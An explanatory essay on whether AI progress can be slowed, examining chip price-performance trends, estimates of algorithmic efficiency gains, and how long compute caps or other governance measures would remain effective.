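# Can Progress in AI Hardware and Algorithms Be Slowed? The Evidence

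## What the trends are and what it would mean to slow them

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2010 has rested on two trends. Computer hardware performs more arithmetic per dollar, and the methods for building AI systems need less arithmetic to reach a given level of ability. Companies have added to both trends by buying more hardware every year and using more of it on each system.

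Many people who follow AI believe that policy cannot stop these trends, or could stop them only through measures so extreme that few governments would take them. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about chips and algorithms, and partly on what "stop" and "extreme" mean. People who debate this often define those words differently.

### Chips and Moore's law

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon with a very large number of transistors, tiny switches that together do arithmetic. Training and running an AI system consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU do many of these at the same time. Engineers measure the speed of these chips in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development,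 one chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a leading AI project needs tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The best-known trend in chips is Moore's law. Gordon Moore first described it while running the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until manufacturing defects ruin too many chips, so at any given time a certain number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

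Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into a factor of about 20 from larger chips, about 32 from finer lines and about 100 from what he called device and circuit "cleverness". He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling to slow to about every two years by the end of the decade. This two-year doubling is what people now mean by Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject adds the condition that cost rises only minimally.

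In 1965 Moore wrote that manufacturers could raise the share of working chips as high as was "economically justified", and in 1975 that they could keep reducing defects for as long as the gain was worth the effort. If he was right, the trend he described depends on how much firms choose to invest rather than on a law of nature, and a policy that changed their investment could change the trend.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but AI developers care about price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. The two can grow at different rates because chips also improve through better internal design and less precise arithmetic (common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little room to shrink further). A chip's price alone is also a poor guide to its price-performance. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700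 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI calculates that the newer one did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, averaged over all spending on AI chips, has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. This estimate is based on manufacturers' peak speeds, not the speeds chips achieve in use.

### Training runs and algorithmic improvements

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips process data and gradually adjust the parameters until the model predicts the data well. The run's training compute is the total number of operations it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100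 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some eighty times as much. Researchers also use compute to test ideas before a large run. This experimental compute does not count towards the final model's training compute, but it may greatly affect how fast methods improve.

An algorithmic improvement is a change of method that gets the same result from less compute. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Another is the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained them on. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that correcting this cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of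 the leading models of the time. The term also covers better training data, although data is not an algorithm. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that data may account for most of the gain. If so, a rule that kept new algorithms secret would leave much of this progress unaffected.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates it from price-performance, since both make training cheaper but only one requires new chips. The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They began with a formula that relates a model's error L to its number of parameters N and its quantity of data D:

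L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The remaining letters are constants. The researchers then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a recent model behaves like a larger, older model trained on more data. They fitted the formula to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that these factors had grown fast enough to halve the compute needed for a fixed result about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3x a year. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

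Multiplying training compute by this gain gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some earlier date. If methods have become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods. Effective compute depends on the test used to measure performance, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that it is harder to measure than training compute. The calculation is also accurate only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, which may not be true.

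### Where the growth in compute comes from

Training compute grows when developers use faster chips, use more chips or run them for longer. Epoch AI estimated that for leading models since 2018, chip speed rose by 1.41x a year, the number of chips by 1.69x and the length of training runs by 1.53x. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the same analysis as shares of the growth: about 27% from better chips, 40% from more chips and 33% from longer training.

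The last of these trends, longer training runs, should end even without a policy to slow it. A developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated chips and methods, and would have done better to start later. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take a couple of years. They could compensate by using more chips.

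Faster chips can also cost more, so the split above does not show how much of the growth came from higher spending. That can be estimated from price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. A developer with a fixed budget would have gained only 1.49x a year, from better price-performance. Dividing 5 by 1.49 leaves about 3.4x a year, which has to come from spending more on chip time, through either more chips or longer runs. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

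The result is rough because the two rates cover different periods, but it closely matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5x a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that costs have grown more slowly, by 2.4x a year since 2016. Even at that rate, spending would explain a little over half of a fivefold annual rise in compute.

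Multiplying 5x annual growth in compute by 3x annual gains from algorithms gives 15x annual growth in effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The efficiency figure came from image recognition alone, and the paper states that it is unclear how well the figure represents the rest of AI.

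The same arithmetic shows roughly what would follow if one of the factors stopped growing and the others carried on.

| What stops growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15x | 10 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 5x | 17 months |
| Spending | 4.5x | 18 months |
| Spending and price-performance | 3x | 25 months |
| Spending and algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x | almost 6 years |

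Freezing the budgets for training runs would be a drastic industrial policy. It would greatly slow the growth of effective compute, but on these numbers effective compute would still grow more than fourfold a year.

The table's figures could be wrong for two reasons. First, it treats the factors as independent, and they may not be. If researchers need ever more compute to find better methods, or if the methods help only in ever larger runs, freezing spending would slow algorithmic progress too. Second, the 3x estimate may be off. Ho's own best guess in 2026, which counted the later stages of training that the older estimate left out, was around 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 50x. At 10x, effective compute would still grow about 15x a year with spending frozen, as fast as the table shows it growing with no restriction.

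### Three versions of the claim

Slowing a trend means lowering its yearly growth rate, and halting it means reducing that rate to zero. A delay postpones progress without changing the long-run rate. If growth resumes at the old rate after a six-month pause, everything arrives six months late. If researchers and chip makers kept working during the pause, part of that delay could disappear afterwards.

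The claim that policy cannot control AI progress has three versions. The strong version is that nothing can slow it at all. One clear case in which a restriction slowed the growth of computing power or algorithmic efficiency would refute this. The middle version is that policy can slow progress but never halt it. This is harder to test because no government has halted AI development, so the evidence has to come from other technologies and from studies of how enforcement would work. The weak version is that a halt is possible, but only through extreme measures, and testing it requires first defining which measures count as extreme.

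### Five levels of intervention

The possible measures can be ranked by how much coercion and international agreement they need:

1. **Voluntary company pauses.** A developer stops or postpones its own training runs or releases, with no law requiring it.
2. **Domestic law on siting, licensing or taxation.** A state restricts where companies may build data centres, requires a licence for large training runs, or taxes computing power, all within its own borders.
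3. **Controls on a rival's supply.** One state or bloc withholds chips, or the machines that make them, from another. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.
4. **An international compute cap with inspected chips.** States agree on a legal limit to the size of training runs or to the hardware that anyone may hold, and inspectors check where the chips are and what they are doing.
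5. **Limits on chip production or on research itself.** States forbid the making of better chips, or the search for better algorithms, and back the ban with sanctions or force.

The ranking is by severity, and a less severe measure could still have a larger effect. For example, a domestic law in a country with most of the world's data centres could slow progress more than a treaty with a high cap.

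Levels 2 to 4 work mainly through hardware because, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, chips are much easier to control than algorithms or data, which anyone can copy. Large clusters of chips can be detected by their size and power use, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and inspectors can count the chips a buyer has. The supply chain is also very narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues describe include an international chip registry, physical limits on how many chips can be linked together, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run can start. They list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use,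 but say they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable.

Only level 5 acts directly on algorithmic research, and a cap on hardware is weakest against algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that as methods improve, a dangerous model needs less compute, so the legal limit has to keep falling, and eventually the necessary hardware becomes too small to find. Suppose a model takes 100,000 H100s today. If efficiency kept improving at 3x a year under the cap, about 400 chips would be enough after five years, and a single chip after ten or eleven. The cap might itself slow the research and delay those dates, but it is uncertain by how much.

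When people say that only extreme measures could halt AI, they usually mean levels 4 and 5. Few would dispute that level 5 is extreme, but level 4 is more contentious. It can be called extreme because it would put inspectors inside the data centres of rival military powers and deny companies hardware they could otherwise buy. But a cap need not affect ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale AI hardware and all non-AI hardware from any such scheme. They also devote an appendix to comparing compute with uranium, which states already place under international inspection.

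## Measured rates of hardware and algorithmic progress

How long a cap on hardware would remain effective depends on how fast chips and algorithms keep improving. The data on chips are fairly good, and they show that gains from shrinking transistors, the oldest source of progress, have been weakening for about twenty years. The data on algorithms are much worse, and estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result range from about 1.3x to about 60x a year.

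### The end of Dennard scaling

For several decades, shrinking a transistor made it take up less room, switch faster and use less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 how manufacturers could get all three benefits at once. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), times the square of its voltage, times the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor, its capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of its voltage by a factor of 2, while its switching speed rises by a factor of 1.4. The transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast without getting any hotter.

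This rule, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when off. A lower voltage requires a lower switching threshold, and leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By the time chips ran at about one volt, leakage already made up a large part of their power use. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, but the heat from each square millimetre now rose with every generation. Clock speeds, which had climbed for decades, levelled off at a few billion cycles per second. Designers used the extra transistors to add parallel processing units. This suited AI better than most software because training consists largely of multiplications that can run at the same time.

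### Density, memory and the cost of a transistor

Transistors have kept shrinking since then, but more slowly. (Names such as "28 nm" and "3 nm" are now labels for successive generations of manufacturing process, though such names once referred to a length on the chip.) The densest chips from TSMC's 3 nm process, in use since 2023, have about 35% more transistors per unit of area than the densest 5 nm chips of 2020. Doubling every two years would have given about 180% more. The comparison exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, since the 5 nm chips were ahead of the trend when they appeared.

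On-chip memory has done worse. When a chip can't keep numbers close to its arithmetic units, it must fetch them from slower memory outside, and the units sit idle while they wait. The 2 nm-class processes of TSMC and Intel fit about 38 million bits of on-chip memory into a square millimetre, an improvement of just under 20% after a long gap. In the industry's own forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the expected date for lines with a half-pitch of 8 nm (half the distance from one line to the next) has moved from 2028 to 2033. Its editors think the delay may partly reflect better packaging and design, which make finer lines less urgent.

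Analysts disagree about when the fall in cost per component that Moore described in 1965 ended. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes two analyses that date the end to the 28 nm generation, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, published one in 2014, and Milind Shah of Google later reached the same conclusion. Earlier generations had each cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. According to Shah, the cost stayed flat or rose after 28 nm.

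The industry analyst Ben Bajarin argues in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) that cost per transistor was roughly flat for years, with marginal gains, and began to rise only at 2 nm. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 with TSMC's 5 nm process and about $11 with A16, the generation after 2 nm. One reason is the rising cost of factories. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs an estimated $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16. Manufacturers previously reused 60% to 70% of their equipment from one generation to the next, but the new transistor designs make much of it obsolete.

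Both dates are uncertain. Or-Bach's company sells an alternative to shrinking. Bajarin's model is proprietary, he had to piece together its inputs, and he trusts the direction of the curve more than its level. One of those inputs is the price of a wafer, so part of the increase could be TSMC's profit rather than its costs. But all three men agree that the steady fall of about 30% a generation is over, and none of them blames regulation for it.

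### Performance per dollar

Arithmetic kept getting cheaper after 2012, even if transistors stopped getting much cheaper. Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a gain of 33% a year. For the processors that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspects that part of this faster growth came from laboratories choosing better chips rather than from improvements in the chips themselves.

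The 49% a year given earlier comes from the newer Epoch AI series, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount paid for them. The series covers only twelve quarters, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%.

| Series | Period | Gain in performance per dollar |
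|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best graphics processors each month | 2006–2021 | 26% a year |
| Epoch AI, all graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 33% a year |
| Epoch AI, graphics processors used in AI research | 2006–2021 | 40% a year |
| Epoch AI, AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% a year |

Performance per dollar has probably grown by between a quarter and a half each year for a long time, through the end of Dennard scaling and the stall in transistor costs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% a year for computing in general over six decades. The table is not good evidence that growth has accelerated, because the series cover different chips and the estimate for processors used in AI research has a wide interval, from about 25% to 57% a year.

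The gains also came in jumps. From 2023 to the middle of 2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled within a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave only about a quarter more performance per dollar than one bought at the start of 2023. Nearly all the improvement came from replacing one generation with the next, so a trend measured over a single year depends heavily on whether buyers changed generations that year.

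Prices also reflect more than technology. Google's TPU v6e has about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Export rules also affect the average, which includes the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China within American limits. The H20 offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

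### What replaced the shrinking transistor

TSMC makes both Nvidia's H100 and the newer GB300 on processes of the 5 nm generation, yet the GB300 has 2.3 times the performance per dollar, according to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025. Most of that gain did not come from smaller transistors.

Specialised circuits are the largest change. To multiply two numbers, a general-purpose processor reads an instruction, fetches the numbers, multiplies them and stores the result, and most of the energy goes into the steps other than the multiplication. The matrix units in AI chips carry out hundreds or thousands of multiplications and additions for each instruction, and pass numbers directly from one small circuit to the next. They are poor at most other tasks, but AI computation consists mostly of these two operations.

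Chips also compute faster with shorter numbers. Epoch AI explains that a format with more bits is more precise but takes more storage and computation, and that AI developers have moved to shorter formats as chips came to support them. The circuit for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so halving the digits makes room for several circuits in the place of one. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year excludes this gain because it is calculated from a chip's speed multiplied by the bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers therefore scores the same as before. Developers who can train with shorter numbers have gained more than 49% a year, but this extra gain will end when the formats can't get any shorter.

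Packaging means joining several pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip. This lets a manufacturer make small pieces with fewer defects, use the newest process only where it is worth the money, and stack memory next to the arithmetic units. However, Tom's Hardware notes that such designs tend to use more power and are hard to engineer, and that space on TSMC's packaging lines is as scarce as space on its best manufacturing lines.

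Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter rose about fortyfold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounted for three quarters of that increase. Growth in quarterly sales of computing power has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

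Bajarin thinks this spending also keeps the most advanced processes going. In his view, AI was the first market large and urgent enough to absorb rising transistor costs, and without it progress at the leading edge would have been much more limited. If he is right, a policy that cut AI spending would also weaken the case for building the next generation of factories, though chip makers' research effort also matters.

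### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers have to infer how fast algorithms improve, and the simplest way is to fix a result and find the least compute that achieves it each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the 44-fold figure as the standard one for computer vision. This progress was in line with that in older fields of computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, who found that better algorithms in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace considered her estimates optimistic because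 people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates based on the compute needed to reach a fixed result can differ about tenfold depending on whether that result is easy or hard, since an old method might need almost unlimited compute to match today's best systems. For image recognition, it estimated that the required compute halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. A nine-month halving time is equivalent to a 2.5x reduction each year.

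For language models, researchers mostly use regression on models that already exist. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 has separate terms for parameters and data, but a version with data alone is enough to show how the method works:

ln L = c − β ln D − gY

Here L is the part of a model's error that more data could remove, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year and c is a constant. The number β describes how quickly L falls as D increases, and g describes how quickly L falls each year when D stays the same. A year of progress in methods therefore reduces L as much as multiplying the data by e^(g/β). For example, if g and β are both 0.04, a year of progress with the same amount of data reduces L by about 4%, and so does using 2.7 times as much data with the same methods.

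Researchers never observe an old method at today's scale, or a new method with its improvements removed, so the regression divides credit between scale and date by assuming that the formula is right and that methods improve by the same percentage every year. Ho and colleagues used this approach to estimate progress of 3x a year, or more precisely a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, while the compute used in training runs grew about ten-million-fold. When Anson Ho listed the 3x estimate again in Epoch AI's newsletter, newer data had widened the range to 1.5x–64x a year.

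### Later estimates

Regression on error stops being useful when developers no longer publish their models' error, and ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

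To turn capability into compute they assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because the models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a given capability needed less compute each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

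The estimate's weakness is its exponent, k, because small differences in it greatly change the result. The three families gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply gains of about 5x, 4x and 20x a year. Statistical error widens the range to between 1x, which would mean no progress, and 50x. The values of k are based on only twelve models, and the researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 family, which produced the highest figure, though they don't know what is wrong with it.

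Aaron Scher published an even higher estimate in the same month, December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. For each level of an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before, and drew a line through them to see how fast the required compute fell. The median across levels was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

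The slopes ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, which is reason for caution. Scher illustrates how the method can mislead with the level that had the steepest slope. Grok 3, which was trained with a very large amount of compute, was the first model to pass it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less, though nobody had made a breakthrough in that week. Without Grok 3, the slope is still above 3,000x a year. In the discussion below the essay, a critic argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44x and 16x. The critic withdrew the claim but still objected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks. After considering other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

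Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes that he is no expert on language models, is at the other end. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that improvements to the learning algorithm, excluding the transformer, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. This split is his guess, meant to show that his view fits the facts. Excluding cheaper hardware leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9x a year.

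| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms alone, after the transformer | 1.3x | not given |
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | not given |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.4x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x–50x |
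| Scher, median | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2x–200x, around a best guess of 20x |
| Scher, weighted | The same | 57x | the same |

Summaries for policymakers report different parts of this table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* gives 3x to 60x.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes between catching up, which means matching an existing model with less compute, and progress at the frontier, which means the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, given the compute available. Catching up is probably easier, because a developer knows that the goal is possible and can often use the leading model to train its own. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97%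 of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like better efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher included them.

Later models also use more compute to answer a question because they work through long chains of reasoning. Scher's figures compare only training compute, so some of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. Estimates based on the price of using a model avoid this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one such estimate, which found that the price for open models to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2x a year (interval 1.5x to 6.8x), after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

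Byrnes raises the possibility of double counting. Suppose a new chip can handle numbers with fewer bits, and engineers change the training software to work with them. A developer may report the saving as algorithmic progress, while an analyst records it as cheaper hardware. Anyone who then multiplies hardware progress by algorithmic progress to get effective compute counts the saving twice.

Other problems are statistical, and Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, identified the most serious one. The regression wrongly treats every developer in a given year as equally good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' own methods can change the compute needed for the same capability by up to 61x. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill examines what happens if developers choose their scale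 after seeing how good their methods are. If the best developers also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the effect of their skill to scale and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they can win without it, the regression overstates algorithmic progress. In his simulations, the regression estimated a true rate of 45% a year as 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other.

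Whitfill also found a sign of which flaw is present. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β, which measures how strongly error responds to more data, is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' regression had given about 0.04. In the simplified formula above, with error still falling 4% a year, a year of progress would be worth only 11% more data if β is 0.37, compared with 2.7 times as much data if β is 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the growth rate is overstated ninefold, and the compute needed for a fixed result halves in about six years rather than eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their data. Ho has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks several-fold gains a year are likely, because quite different methods support that conclusion.

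It is also hard for a regression to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its date, because larger models tend to be more recent. Ho, Denain and colleagues gave this as their reason for estimating k within single families. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of what looks like progress over time is an effect of growing compute, because their experiments indicate that some improvements save more in larger runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most of the advance at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while methods shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. By contrast, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods at constant compute account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gains each year.

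Picking one number would be overconfident given the evidence, so any calculation that depends on the rate has to use the full range.

### How long a fixed compute limit would last

Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and governments limit every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit blocks the capability until better methods cut the compute required 100-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln 100 / ln r years.

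A developer who wants to train in secret cares about the cost of training as well as the number of operations, and that cost also falls as chips improve. The last column below adds a 49% annual gain in price-performance, which applies only if chips keep improving and the developer can buy the new ones.

| Gain from methods per year | Years until compute needed falls 100-fold | Years until cost falls 100-fold |
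|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| 3x | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A fixed limit with a hundredfold margin would fail in about four years at 3x a year and about one year at 60x, so the twentyfold gap between these estimates changes the time by less than a factor of four. The low estimates matter more for policy. At 1.3x, the margin would last well over a decade, and if Whitfill's ninefold correction applied in full to a rate of 3x, the margin would last nearly forty years. However, Byrnes's 1.3x excludes improvements in data, which a developer under a cap would certainly use. The nanochat comparison includes them and gives about seven years.

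The rate also depends on whether a large model with the capability in question already exists. If one does, developers can distil it, and the rates for catching up apply. If governments set the limit before anyone trains such a model, developers have nothing to distil and must find the whole saving through better methods of their own. Scher's 16x to 60x comes from years when larger models kept appearing for others to learn from, so it is a poor guide to how fast a limit would erode if nobody could train a larger one.

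### What the trends leave open

The hardware record suggests that these trends depend on circumstances and can slow without any law. Dennard scaling ended because of current leakage, cost per transistor stopped falling because factories and processes became more expensive, and the growth of chip sales dropped from about 6x a year to 2.5x. Designers also readily found substitutes, so a policy that blocked only smaller transistors would not have affected specialised circuits, lower-precision numbers, packaging or larger budgets.

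The record is less informative for algorithms, because the possible causes of progress all grew at once. Training compute rose about 5x a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites staff growth at AI laboratories of about 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The same data fit three explanations, which have different implications for a cap on compute. If methods improve because time passes and ideas spread, a cap would hardly slow them. If they improve because more people work on them, a cap would slow them only to the extent that it discouraged hiring. If they improve because researchers can run more and larger experiments, a cap would slow them a great deal.

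Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, face the same problem with a broader measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete. Compute and this time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so predicting the effect of a slowdown requires a model of how compute affects algorithms. Ho, writing in early 2026, points to one partial exception. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. But this is weak evidence about the effect of a cap, since developers could still spend more on data and experiments.

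Whitfill suggests two ways to get better evidence. Researchers can run experiments in which they assign compute or algorithms themselves, or look for an event that changed how much compute some developers had for reasons unrelated to the quality of their methods.

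## Whether hardware progress responds to research effort, production and supply shocks

Cutting chip production or research budgets could greatly slow the fall in computing prices if prices fall because firms make more chips and hire more researchers, but not if they fall simply because time passes. Trend data alone can't separate these explanations, because production and research have nearly always increased over time. The most useful cases are the few in which a war, a flood or a fire changed production for reasons unrelated to the technology.

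### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists use the name Moore's law for a broader claim than the doubling of transistors. In this version, the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time:

c = c₀ e^(−mt)

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₀ is its cost at the start, t is the time in years and m is the rate of decline. The formula has no term for research, spending or production. Its older rival comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

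c = c₀ x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, measured as a multiple of its starting level, and w describes how strongly cost responds to it. Each doubling of x lowers the unit cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if w is 0.32. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing.

Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 devices, the latest at a cost of $100, and that cumulative production then doubles every year. After five years they have made 32,000 and the cost is $33. An analyst can say that cost falls 20% a year or 20% per doubling, and both statements fit the data perfectly. The two laws give different forecasts only if the growth of production changes:

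| Production after year 5 | Total made by year 10 | Cost in year 10, Moore's law | Cost in year 10, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total keeps doubling every year | 1,024,000 | $11 | $11 |
| Yearly output stays at 16,000 | 112,000 | $11 | $22 |
| Production stops | 32,000 | $11 | $33 |

Even under Wright's law, freezing yearly output only slows the decline in cost. Cumulative output keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

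Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the laws on 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to aluminium and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years. At each point in a record, they fitted the laws to the earlier data and checked the forecasts against the later data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

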